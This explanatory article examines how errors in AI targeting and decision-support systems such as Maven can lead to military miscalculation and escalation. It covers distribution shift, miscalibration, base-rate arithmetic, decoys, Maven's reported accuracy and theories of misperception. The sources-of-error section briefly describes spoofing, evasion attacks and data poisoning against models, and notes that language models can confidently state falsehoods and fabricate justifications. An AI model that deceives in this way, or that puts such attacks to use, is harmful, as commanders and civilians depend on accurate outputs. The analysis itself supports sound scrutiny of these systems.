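# Military miscalculation from unreliable or manipulated AI outputs and data

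## How AI outputs reach a military decision

An AI decision support system is software that uses AI to gather, interpret or rank information, or to propose actions, for a person who makes the decision. Armed forces use these systems to analyze drone video, satellite images, intercepted communications and their own paperwork. Commanders use the results to decide what to attack, what to leave alone and how to interpret an opponent's movements. If an output or the data behind it is wrong, a commander may miscalculate, which means deciding to use, threaten or withhold force based on a false belief about facts, intentions or likely consequences.

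Commanders used computers to support their decisions long before AI. The older tools follow fixed rules, such as a formula for an aircraft's range based on its fuel and speed, so the same input always gives the same answer. The newer ones extract statistical patterns from large datasets (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024, *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*), and it is often hard to trace how they get from input to output. They commonly use two kinds of model. Computer vision models find and label objects in images or video. Language models, trained on very large amounts of text, can answer questions in ordinary language, summarise reports and draft plans.

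Nadibaidze and colleagues group the systems by whether they describe a situation, predict what will happen, or prescribe a course of action. One platform can do all three, but its outputs do not deserve equal trust. An analyst can check a vehicle count against the image, but has no comparable way to check a forecast of enemy action until the moment has passed. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) compares such forecasts with weather prediction, which is reliable only a week or so ahead even though it rests on physical laws and dense measurements. It also cites research showing that few tactical or operational models not based on physics have ever been adequately validated.

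### Advice and autonomous weapons

Decision support systems differ from autonomous weapons, though the two are often discussed together. Under Pentagon policy, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human input. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2021) explains that such a weapon triggers its own strike when sensor readings fit a general "target profile", so the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* discusses the Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets or target groups that an operator has selected.

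The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that these definitions depend on the operator's role and very little on how advanced the technology is, and that international forums have not agreed on a definition. The American wording may change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that.

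With a decision support system, a person still selects the target, but may decide less than that suggests. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate by the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof that intelligence staff do roughly 85 to 90 percent of the work of targeting. By the time a commander approves a target, most of the reasoning that made it one is already done. For the same reason, Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support", which implies that the software strengthens human judgement when it may sometimes weaken it.

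### One sighting, six stages

In a hypothetical case, a drone films a flatbed truck beside a walled yard at dusk. A tarpaulin on the truck covers steel pipe for a village well.

The first stage is the drone's sensor, where dust and failing light blur the outline of the load. The drone also stamps each frame with a time and a position. If its satellite navigation is off by a few hundred metres, a truck on the public road appears to be inside the yard.

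Software then matches that position with the target database, the authoritative record of sites and their military or civilian function that planners use to prepare strikes. The database lists the yard as a "rocket store", but an analyst wrote that entry six years ago, and a farm cooperative has since moved in. Unless the entry includes its provenance (the record of where the data came from, when, and what has been done to it), nobody further along in the process can see how old the claim is. A later section examines a case relevant to this stage, the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

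Next, a computer-vision model compares the image with patterns learned from its training pictures and returns a label with a score, such as "rocket launcher, 0.87." The model can only choose among the labels it has, so if its developers never included one for trucks carrying pipe, the closest label available may be "rocket launcher." The score can be read as a probability only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that labels scored 0.87 are correct about 87 percent of the time.

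The display shows a coloured box around the truck. The box may look the same whether the confidence score was 0.87 or 0.99, and the display omits the second-ranked label, perhaps "civilian lorry". A language model might then add a summary such as "launcher seen at known rocket store", which combines two weak pieces of information in a way that makes them seem to corroborate each other.

Staff review is meant to catch such errors. An analyst replays the video, someone else checks the list of protected sites, and a lawyer may look at the file. But if they all rely on the same clip and the same old list entry, the additional reviewers add less than their number suggests. They may also be short of time or inclined to accept what the screen shows, a tendency measured in experiments on how people use machine advice.

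The commander receives a target, a recommended weapon and perhaps a ranking of alternatives. She considers them alongside her own beliefs about how urgent the threat is and how others will react. If she approves the strike, the last step is to assess the damage. An assessment that reads "launcher destroyed" may enter the records as a confirmed fact and, if it is wrong, contribute to later mistakes.

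"Kill chain" is the military term for the sequence of detecting a possible target, identifying it, approving a strike, striking and assessing the result. Real kill chains are less orderly than this, and Nadibaidze and colleagues describe "kill webs" in which several AI systems feed outputs to one another at different stages. Errors can therefore enter at several points and reach the decision by different routes.

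The chain can also fail by missing a real target. If the tarpaulin does hide a launcher but the model labels it "lorry", no box appears and the commander receives no alert. She then withholds force because she wrongly believes there is no launcher. Such failures leave little trace because nobody reviews a target that the software never proposed.

### Four sources of error

The Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, written in 2012, listed causes of failure that included human error, poor interaction between people and machines, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors and enemy cyber attacks. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduced the list at the time. Most of these causes also apply to AI systems that give advice. It helps to sort the causes of wrong outputs into four kinds.

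Equipment and software have faults, such as when a clock drifts, a data link drops frames, or a programmer swaps two coordinates. Language models can also produce errors when their code has no bugs. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warns that they can present false statements with confidence and fabricate justifications for them.

A model's performance also declines when the data it receives in use differ from the data it was trained on, a difference called distribution shift. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to spot flooded buildings from overhead images of Houston. It would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. They also note that models of shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. Operators do not always notice the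 decline. The yard's entry in the example became outdated in a similar way, although it was a record and not a model. It was once true, but conditions had since changed.

Incomplete or biased data can cause a system to produce misleading outputs from the start. CSET notes that sensor placement skews what a military knows. For example, a force that flies its drones mostly over one district will find most of its suspicious trucks there, even if other districts have just as many. CSET also notes that data about war is scarce.

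An opponent can also deliberately cause wrong outputs by interfering at any of the early stages. Spoofing sends false signals, such as false positions, that a sensor or receiver accepts as real. An evasion attack alters an input, for instance by changing how a vehicle looks, so that a trained model misreads it. Data poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from, so that it later gives wrong outputs.

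All four can look identical to a commander, who may see the same box around a truck in each case, but they call for different remedies. Routine testing has a fair chance of finding a coding error. It will reveal little about how the system will perform on next season's terrain if the testers only have last season's pictures. An opponent who learns of a defence can also try to work around it.

Human error is deliberately not one of the four. In the truck example, people could stop the false label or let it through, but they did not produce it.

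### A wrong strike and a wrong judgement about a state

Hitting the pipe truck is a miscalculation about an object, based on a false belief about what it is or where it is. The harm, though terrible for the people nearby, may go no further. A miscalculation about another state is based on a false belief about what its government intends, what it will tolerate or how it will respond. A staff that mistakes a military exercise for preparation to attack has miscalculated about another state, perhaps before anyone fires a shot.

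One can lead to the other. Suppose the truck belonged to engineers from a neighbouring country, whose government had warned that it would treat any attack on them as an act of war, and the commander's staff had dismissed the warning as a bluff. A deliberate strike on the truck would then widen the war through inadvertent escalation, in which one side's deliberate act crosses a line that it did not know, or did not believe, the other side held. Even a correct label on the truck would not have changed the staff's belief that the neighbour was bluffing.

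Proposals for military AI cover judgements about both targets and governments. Probasco and colleagues collected proposed tasks from officials and vendors, including selecting artillery targets, giving early warning of preparations for war, and forecasting political instability. Nadibaidze and colleagues found that, as of September 2024, most reported examples of actual use were at the operational and tactical levels, where forces find and rank targets, and that few details existed about strategic uses. Public records can therefore provide more evidence about wrong strikes than about wrong judgements of governments.

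### The Maven Smart System

The best documented of these systems is the American Maven Smart System, a software platform that puts much of the six-stage path on one screen. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to search drone video with computer vision because the cameras recorded far more than analysts could watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor.

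CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives the fullest account of how Maven is used. The version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models find possible targets in live video, and the platform puts a yellow box around each. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. A user can pick a detected target, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. People are supposed to validate the labels during this process.

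Language models let users query the data in plain language and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Anthropic's Claude has filled that role, but the company and the Pentagon clashed in 2026 over limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. CSIS could not say which model would replace it. The change matters for reliability because tests of one language model are a poor guide to another's errors.

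Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Consolidating these systems into one platform removes the mistakes made in copying, but it may also remove occasions when two systems disagreed and somebody asked why.

Most of the published figures measure speed. With Maven's help, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports a figure from Stanley of 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of roughly 20 people matched the output of a 2003 Iraq war cell of more than 2,000. The head of the agency that then ran Maven's computer vision has said the system can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. If 20 people divided those equally,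 they would have 72 seconds for each recommendation. The two numbers come from different settings, and a cell need not take up every recommendation, so the calculation suggests possible pressure on reviewers but does not show what any unit has done.

There is less evidence on accuracy. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but the gains it documents are in speed and staffing. The same agency head has claimed that the agency's models equal or exceed human performance at detecting, classifying and tracking objects. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early uses in Somalia. It found that civilian harm rose after the US began using AI in targeting, and it found no evidence that the technology had reduced that harm. This does not show that AI caused the rise, but it is a reason not to treat greater precision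 as an established benefit.

### Who uses such systems

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, according to officials. Every US regional command uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). A new licence has made it available to the whole Marine Corps, including reserves, since October 1, 2026, and Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports that the Marines now file their situation reports through a Maven application. Maven also covers logistics, readiness and budgeting, as Edwards (2026) describes in *Cameron Stanley*. An error in a supply record is not directly tied to a strike, but it can still mislead a commander about what her own forces can do.

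NATO acquired a version of Maven in March 2025. The public record on other forces is less complete, and Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that outsiders often cannot tell which technology a system contains or what part it played in a given attack. Their review covers Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, three systems that Israel reportedly used in Gaza after October 7, 2023. It also treats the war in Ukraine as a main case of AI decision support. The United States used Maven to pass target coordinates to Ukrainian forces in 2022.

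The evidence on China is more about development than use. The People's Liberation Army has invited proposals for software to model command decisions at battalion and company level, and a Chinese firm, StarSee, has marketed a "Real-time Combat Intelligence Guidance System". Probasco and colleagues take both examples from a 2021 study, so the examples show an interest that is at least five years old but do not show what Chinese units have in service today.

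## Theory: how wrong information turns into miscalculation

When a detector labels a truck as a launcher, a commander needs to know how likely the label is to be right. The detector's accuracy figures are not enough to work this out, because the answer also depends on how rare launchers are and what else could set off an alarm. Simple arithmetic shows how much these factors matter. Theories about why states misjudge each other are less exact, but several depend on the same factors.

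### Ten launchers among 10,000 objects

Suppose a surveillance system examines 10,000 objects, of which 10 are missile launchers. Its detector finds 90 percent of launchers, so it flags 9 and misses 1. Its false-positive rate is 1 percent, so it also wrongly flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless objects. The staff receive about 109 alarms, of which about 8 percent are correct.

The figure is low because real targets are rare among the objects the system examines. Their share, called the base rate, is 1 in 1,000 here. If 1,000 of the objects were launchers, the same detector would flag 900 of them and 90 harmless objects, so 91 percent of its alarms would be right. A unit that tests its detector on a range full of launchers and then flies it over ordinary countryside could badly overestimate how reliable its alarms are, even if the error rates are the same in both places.

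The same calculation works with odds. Before any alarm, the odds that an object is a launcher are 1 to 999. A launcher is 90 times as likely as a harmless object to trigger the detector (90 percent against 1 percent), so an alarm multiplies the odds by 90, to about 1 to 11. Statisticians call this multiplier the likelihood ratio. If launchers and harmless objects produce a piece of evidence equally often, its ratio is 1 and it does not change the odds, however striking it looks on a screen.

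Suppose a second system with the same error rates checks the 109 flagged objects. Its mistakes are independent of the detector's, meaning that it is no more likely to flag a harmless object the detector flagged than any other harmless object. On average it confirms 8.1 of the 9 launchers and 1 of the 100 harmless objects, so about 89 percent of confirmed alarms are correct. But the two checks together miss 1.9 of the 10 launchers, compared with 1 for the detector alone.

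The benefit of a second check depends almost entirely on the two systems making errors independently. If the false alarms come from wrong entries in the target database, and the second system uses the same database, it confirms the same 109 objects and an alarm is still right only 8 percent of the time. Staff who assume the two confirmations are independent will mistake an 8 percent chance for an 89 percent one. Even if only one false alarm in ten comes from a source that both checks use, a confirmed alarm is right about 43 percent of the time.

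An opponent then sets out 50 decoys, and each check mistakes a decoy for a real launcher 90 percent of the time. About 40 decoys pass both checks. These outnumber the 8 real launchers, so only about 16 percent of confirmed alarms are correct.

| Procedure | Launchers flagged (average) | Other objects flagged (average) | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 9 | 100 | 8% |
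| Two independent checks | 8.1 | 1 | 89% |
| Two checks using the same database | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Two independent checks, 50 decoys added | 8.1 | 41.5 | 16% |

Decoys are worse than random errors because repeated checks do not remove them. Random errors fall on different objects each time, so a second look removes most of them. These decoys pass each check as often as real launchers do, so the check has a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two. A third check of the same kind would raise the share of real launchers among the objects that pass only from 16.3 to 16.7 percent. Further checks could not raise it above that, because only 10 of the 60 launcher-like objects are real. Each extra check would also lose another tenth of the remaining launchers.

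A second check of a different kind would help more. If decoys passed it only 10 percent of the time, a confirmed alarm would be right about 60 percent of the time, at least until the opponent learned of the check and built better decoys.

The example assumes that the staff know the error rates and the number of launchers. In a war they would have to estimate both while the opponent tried to hide real launchers and plant false ones.

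### How governments misread each other

Judging what another government intends is a similar problem, but without 10,000 cases to count. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) used psychological experiments and diplomatic history to suggest that leaders tend to fit new information into what they already believe, especially when the information is ambiguous and the belief is firm. In one experiment he cites, people took longer to recognise playing cards with the suits and colours reversed, and sometimes mistook them at first for normal cards.

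Jervis did not think this was simply irrational. No theory explains every fact, and an analyst who changed her mind with every odd report would be no better off. He pointed out that Churchill did not weigh each Nazi action with an open mind either, but held a firm view that turned out to be correct.

Jervis also proposed that leaders overlook how well the evidence for their own theory fits other theories. In 1940 Britain and Norway detected German ships moving toward Norway, yet the invasion surprised them. They expected the ships to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic, and the early course was the same for either plan. Each sighting seemed to confirm what they expected, but it was about equally likely under both plans (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Sharper images of the same ships on the same course would not have helped them tell the two plans apart.

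AI could make this kind of error more frequent. If a staff asks a system to search for signs of attack, the system will find some, and many of them will also fit an exercise. Jervis also hypothesises that leaders tend to see other states as more hostile, centralised and coordinated than they are. If a mislabelled truck led to a strike, the government that owned the truck might therefore see the strike as deliberate policy.

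Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, adds that war is especially likely when a state underestimates an adversary's strength and exaggerates its hostility. A single AI system could contribute to both errors by missing enemy units and by reporting preparations for an attack that nobody is planning. Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, traces several paths from such errors to war, including overconfidence, arms races, pre-emptive strikes and a failure to prepare. He also includes mistakes about third states that might join the war.

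These are hypotheses drawn from history, and they are hard to test. Scholars study conflict more than peace, so, as Jervis concedes, they know little about how accurately states on good terms perceive each other. A single outcome also doesn't show whether a probability estimate was wrong. A leader who put the chance of an attack at 90 percent may have judged well even if no attack came.

Jervis's argument applies even without time pressure, since people misread ambiguous evidence even with weeks to think. It also applies to leaders who don't trust machines too much. A leader who distrusts an AI system may still accept the outputs that suit her and dismiss the rest.

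### Why states cannot simply ask

Wrong beliefs about an opponent are dangerous, so governments have a reason to correct them before fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments would ever fail to do this. War is costly, so there should usually be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting.

His example is a dispute over $100 in which fighting costs each side $20. If each has an even chance of winning, war is worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), and both sides do better with any split that gives each more than $30. If both are sure they will win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy them both. With these costs, no deal is possible once the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 140 percent. If each side's forecasting software gave it a 75 percent chance of victory, the estimates would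 total 150 percent, which is already too high for a deal.

For Fearon, though, a disagreement of this kind is only a partial explanation, because the two sides could compare what they know. The obstacle is that each has a reason to misrepresent its private information. Suppose state A is deciding how much disputed land to seize, and would take less if state B announced that it would fight. B would then make the announcement whether or not it was true, so A would learn nothing from it. Signals are more credible when they are costly to send, and Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops and signing alliance treaties.

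This suggests that AI might help a government in a crisis more by tracking costly acts, such as the movement of divisions, than by summarising official statements. A bluffing government would make the same statements as a sincere one, so a language model's summary of them would not help distinguish the two. Software that tracked divisions could help do so, but only if the divisions it detected were real.

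More information would do little about Fearon's other main cause of war, the commitment problem. Two governments may know of a deal that both prefer to war, yet fail to reach it because one would have a reason to break it later. A declining state may attack a rising one for this reason, even if it accurately judges the rising state's forces and present intentions.

Fearon's theory treats each state as a single rational actor, and under its strict definition of rationality, two sides with the same information must reach the same estimate. Real military staffs might reach different ones. For example, two armies could feed identical satellite images into different AI models and get different forecasts. Fearon would class this as bounded rationality, meaning limits on the ability to work through a complex problem, which he leaves out of his account. His theory therefore covers only part of the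 risk that software adds.

### Prediction and judgement

A commander must also judge how to act on a forecast. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that machine learning makes statistical prediction cheaper, which increases the value of the good data and clear judgement that prediction depends on. Both may be too scarce in war. Their framework divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action, according to Georgia Tech, where Lindsay works.

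*Prediction, Judgment and Uncertainty* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2017) defines judgement as working out payoffs, or how good or bad each possible result would be. Suppose an alarm reports a missile launcher with an 89 percent chance of being right, the target is otherwise a civilian truck, and holding fire has a payoff of zero. If a commander thinks hitting a truck is five times as bad as destroying a launcher is good, striking has the higher expected payoff whenever the chance is above about 83 percent, so she should strike. If she thinks it is ten times as bad, the threshold rises to about 91 percent and she should hold fire, even though the prediction is the same.

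The economic model includes a safe action, which has the same payoff whatever the facts are. Commanders seldom have one. Holding fire on a truck does little harm if it is carrying pipe, but many people may die if it is carrying a missile.

The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Prediction Machines* summarises the three economists' view that AI is best suited to cases where data are rich and people can be confident in the predictions. A military may have plenty of data on the routine movements of an opponent's supply trucks, but it will have very little on how that opponent's leaders behave on the eve of a war, because there have been few such occasions.

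According to the abstract reproduced in Mind Matters' *Study* (2022), Goldfarb and Lindsay expect armed forces that adopt AI to become more complex organisations, because they'll need people to manage data and exercise judgement across many tasks. They also expect data and judgement to become attractive targets for rivals. The 50 decoys are a simple attack on data. On this view, wars involving AI will be full of uncertainty, friction and controversy, and people will matter more than before.

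That forecast assumes that armed forces recognise how much judgement they need and pay for it. A force that trusted its software too readily could skip the extra staff and the arguments. It would make decisions faster, but they would contain more undetected errors.

### Less time to decide

Other writers expect AI to make war faster. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview by the political scientist Denise Garcia, argues that forces that process information more quickly push their rivals to do the same. Each side then has less time for human judgement, and commanders may act on a recommendation without waiting for a detailed analysis.

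In the launcher example, suppose the second check takes an hour but the commander believes she has 20 minutes. She must act on a single check or not act at all. With only one check, the chance that the alarm is right drops from 89 to 8 percent, although neither system has become less accurate.

*AI and International Security*, a study by Puscas for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, describes a hypothetical air defence system that mistakes glare on the horizon for a missile attack and starts to launch interceptors within eight seconds. Other states' early-warning systems then register the interceptors as an incoming threat, and those states may order a counter-attack. Puscas also notes that people tend to trust AI systems more in many high-stress situations. If so, time pressure could weaken human review even when there is still time for it.

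Faster software could also give leaders more time. Suppose a government has 30 minutes between a warning and the expected impact, and its analysts need 20 minutes to assess the warning. If software cuts the assessment to 5 minutes, leaders have 25 minutes to decide instead of 10. That gain may vanish if the opponent uses similar software to attack with less warning.

The pessimistic argument therefore requires both fast machines and at least one side that believes it gains by acting first. Jervis described that second condition in 1988 for nuclear war between the superpowers. Both sides prefer peace as long as they expect unlimited damage from war. But if one side concludes that war is inevitable, it must choose between striking first and being struck first, and vulnerable command and communication systems can make striking first look better. Where neither side holds such beliefs, faster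 assessment is mostly a benefit.

### Nuclear forces and deception

AI could make a nuclear crisis more dangerous even if it plays no part in the launch decision. Puscas draws on James Johnson's work on AI and nuclear risk to describe how this could happen. AI can make non-nuclear weapons faster and more precise, and better sensors can help them find their targets. A state may then fear for its second-strike forces, the nuclear weapons meant to survive an attack so that it can retaliate. It might respond by adopting a doctrine of limited nuclear use against an opponent with stronger conventional forces.

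Inadvertent escalation could result if one side believes it is attacking ordinary military targets while the other sees the beginning of an attempt to disarm it. That fear can arise even if the AI works poorly because, as Puscas notes, states may overestimate an adversary's AI or misjudge how the adversary uses it. Johnson's argument thus requires each side to know little about the other's systems, but it holds even if neither side trusts its own.

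How much a state should fear for its launchers depends on whether AI can find them, and the earlier arithmetic gives some reason to doubt that it can. Two independent checks miss 1.9 of 10 launchers on average, and even one surviving nuclear launcher could be disastrous for the attacker. With 50 decoys, the attacker must hit about 50 objects to destroy 8 launchers. Edward Geist's *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) argues that AI may help states deceive as well as detect. If so, deception could protect the forces that deterrence depends on.

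But deterrence depends on what the attacker believes about its detector. A government that does not know about the decoys may think it has an 89 percent success rate and attack. In that case, the decoys protect the launchers but do not prevent the war. To deter an attack, the defender has to convince the attacker that the detector may be fooled, without revealing how.

AI failures can also lead to escalation more directly, and CSET describes three types. In accidental escalation, an offensive operation that uses AI, or interferes with an opponent's AI, sets off failures that nobody foresaw. In inadvertent escalation, an insecure or badly trained system puts false information into a decision. Deliberate escalation can follow when a government discovers that someone has compromised one of its AI systems and starts to doubt whether its critical forces will work or survive. If war seems close,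 that doubt may be enough for it to decide to act while it can, even if none of the system's outputs were wrong.

According to CSET, strategists in both the United States and China expect AI to allow better and faster decisions. But Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found defence experts who thought technical problems might prevent China from gaining the advantages it wants from military AI. Such doubts could make a military staff less likely to act on a false alarm, but could also lead it to dismiss a true one.

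### The case that AI reduces miscalculation

The historical failures described so far all happened without AI, and there are many others. Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, Washington told General Short to expect "hostile action". Washington meant an attack from outside, but Short thought it meant sabotage. Jervis adds that Washington wrongly believed Short had received intercepted Japanese diplomatic messages. In November 1942 the Germans saw an Allied convoy in the Mediterranean and took it as confirmation that the Allies would resupply Malta. The landings in North Africa then surprised them.

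Software could plausibly have helped in these cases. A shared platform could have shown Washington which messages Short had seen. A system that compared each convoy sighting with several possible plans could have reported that the sighting fitted a landing as well as a supply run. A well-calibrated detector could show users that an alarm has an 8 percent chance of being right, a figure few people would guess from the detector's error rates.

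Machines might also offset some human habits that make crises dangerous. Jervis describes how people gamble to avoid losses. Given a choice between losing $10 for certain and a 20 percent chance of losing $55, most people take the gamble, although it costs $11 on average. A leader who faces a certain setback may accept a risk of war for the same reason. A machine that set out the expected losses might give her a reason not to take that risk.

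Fearon's theory supports the optimists too. If both sides shared their information and reasoned well, they would agree about their chances in a war and could find a settlement. AI could bring them closer to agreement by revealing what each would prefer to hide. Puscas notes that it might improve early warning by spotting unusual movements of troops or equipment. In the launcher example, if a human analyst makes the first check and an independent AI system makes the second, the chance that an alarm is right rises from 8 to 89 percent, so a commander who refuses the second check accepts far more error than necessary.

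The benefit of an AI check depends on its independence from the human one. It is not independent if the model learned from the analysts' past labels or uses their database. Leaders also need time to read the result, and enough trust to accept an unwelcome one, but not so much that they accept every result. These conditions are easier to meet when the task is counting vehicles than when it is judging intentions.

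Fewer miscalculations would not necessarily mean fewer wars, because accurate information does not always favour peace. Jervis argues that if Britain and France had understood Hitler, they would have fought him much earlier, when they had the advantage. That might have made the war shorter, but it would not have prevented it. He also cites Japan's attack on Russia in 1904, when leaders knew the risks because the army put its chances of victory at only fifty-fifty. Conversely, an exaggerated fear of losing control can keep states away from a crisis.

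It also matters who gets the information. In a simple version of Fearon's model, a state that knows exactly how much its rival would concede before fighting demands that much, and the rival gives way. This avoids war, but the terms give the rival a strong reason to hide more next time or to plant false signs of strength.

Both camps can cite the historical record. Puscas observes that accidental wars have been relatively rare, and that leaders have usually looked for a way out when tensions were very high. If the record is a fair guide, one wrong AI output is unlikely to start a war by itself. But people in those crises had time to hesitate, so the record is less reassuring about systems that would act before anyone could. A later section covers particular false alarms.

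### What each side knows about the other's systems

A government cannot easily prove how good its target-recognition model is without helping a rival defeat it, whereas it can show off missiles in a parade. Fearon's point about private information therefore applies strongly to AI. A state has reason to hide its software's weaknesses and to exaggerate what the software can do in order to deter rivals.

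Suppose state B's early-warning software tends to misclassify a certain kind of exercise as preparation for an attack. If state A knows this, it can warn B before the exercise begins. If A does not know, it may see B go on alert for no apparent reason and conclude that B is planning something. If A knows but is hostile, it can trigger false alarms until B's staff stop believing real ones.

A state can also have trouble convincing its adversary that a strike was a mistake. Suppose A strikes the wrong target because of a software error and says so. A could easily have said the same after a deliberate strike, and would have had reason to. By Fearon's logic, B learns little from the explanation unless A backs it with a concession, such as compensation, a halt to operations or access to the system's records.

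CSET recommends that the United States clarify the safeguards it uses on AI decision support and commit to restraint in attacking other states' AI systems where an attack could cause significant escalation. Describing a safeguard may reassure a rival with only a modest downside. A rival would learn more from published error rates, but it could also use them to choose which decoys to build.

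## Tests of systems that fail without an attacker

The launcher calculation assumed fixed error rates, which no real detector has. A model that finds most tanks in one place may find few in another, and its confidence scores can be equally high in both. An opponent can cause this deliberately, as later sections describe, but it also happens without interference.

### The Air Force missile test

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Defense One, 2021) describes an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer, said the program had performed well in perfect conditions. It first received data from a sensor that looked for one surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it then received data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right "maybe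 about 25 percent of the time".

This is distribution shift, and it follows from how such models learn. Developers give a model thousands of labelled images, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output mostly matches the developers' labels. Those numbers then capture whatever patterns separated the labels in those images. For a missile seen from the side, the patterns might include a long outline and a shadow on the ground. From overhead, the outline is different and the shadow may be gone, but the model still returns the label whose patterns fit most closely. An ordinary model does not separately check whether the picture resembles anything in its training data.

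Simpson was more worried by the program's confidence, which stayed at about 90 percent. By his figures the program was very badly calibrated, because its confidence was 65 percentage points higher than its accuracy. Such a gap can reverse a decision. The commander in the theory section whose threshold was 83 percent would strike on a score of 90 percent, but she would hold back if she knew the program was right only 25 percent of the time. In 100 such strikes she would make 75 mistakes when she expected 10.

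Staff who knew about the gap could relabel the scores so that the display showed 25 percent where it used to show 90. That would restore calibration for this sensor and angle, but not for a different sensor or angle. If every object got the same 25 percent, the detector would still be nearly useless, because a useful score must be higher for real missiles than for other objects, as well as correct on average.

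Simpson's account is good evidence that a very large gap can occur, but weak evidence of how often it occurs in systems that militaries use. The program was experimental and is now at least five years old. He gave round figures in a talk, and the article does not give the number of images they were based on. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles also changed together, so his account does not show which of them caused the drop.

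Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on the technology. But better data may be hard to get. Developers of driverless cars can film more pedestrians, whereas pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from many angles are scarce. Researchers increasingly supplement real pictures with synthetic data, images that software generates from them. These can add angles and backgrounds but may still lack features of the missile that the real images never showed.

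### Maven in the desert, the jungle and the snow

Evidence about a system in military use comes largely from Bloomberg News and its reporter Katrina Manson, who published a history of Project Maven in 2026. She discussed her findings with The Wire China. The Economist, in *Point, click, destroy* (2026), and Kraus, in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026), reviewed the book. Katie Livingstone's article in Air Force Times repeats Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024.

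| Where and when | Reported accuracy of Maven's models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Somalia, first use in 2017 | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Afghanistan | About 70% | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, before retraining | 10% to 30% | The Wire China |
| Overall figure published in 2024 | About 60%, against 84% for human analysts | Air Force Times |
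| The same data, bad weather or poor visibility | Below 30% | Air Force Times |

The drops in performance in the Philippines and Ukraine resemble the Air Force result, but they happened to a system that troops were trying to use. The models had learned to recognise people and vehicles against dusty ground, but in the Philippines the background was green jungle. In Ukraine the models could not recognise objects in snow. They also could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so a commander who relied on them to assess damage could have fired a second missile at a tank that was already destroyed.

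These figures are hard to compare because "accuracy" can mean several things. The launcher detector from the theory section finds 90 percent of launchers and classifies 99 percent of all 10,000 objects correctly, but only 8 percent of its alarms are right. Any of these percentages could be reported as its accuracy. The published Maven figures rarely come with a definition, which may be why accounts of Maven's first months differ so much. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* relays a report of about 80 percent accuracy one week into combat trials, while Kraus describes detections that were mostly wrong.

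The comparison with human analysts is also less certain than it looks. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's report, says the 60 and 84 percent figures come from tests, and that the humans were analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Yet Manson told The Wire China that Maven's team struggled to judge its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance. Both accounts can be true if one unit ran its own comparison, but the 24-point gap would then apply only to that unit's images and tasks. The figures also date from early 2024 at the latest and do not measure the models Maven uses today.

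Suppose, though, that the two figures, 84 percent for the analysts and 60 percent for the software, are the shares of real targets found, and that the analysts' misses are independent of the software's. If both search every image, together they miss only 6 percent of targets (40 percent of 16 percent). If the analysts look only at what the software flags, they confirm 84 percent of 60 percent, or about half of all targets. The same model can therefore make the analysts' results much better or much worse, depending on how they use it. Maven's developers intended the second arrangement, because the software could scan areas too large for people to search. In those areas, half the targets may be far more than anyone would otherwise have found.

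Speed is an advantage in some cases. The Economist describes a drone strike that was about to begin when an analyst noticed a shepherd who had walked into view 40 seconds earlier. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. In Somalia an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. Both are single cases that someone chose to retell, and neither shows how often the software mistook objects for people.

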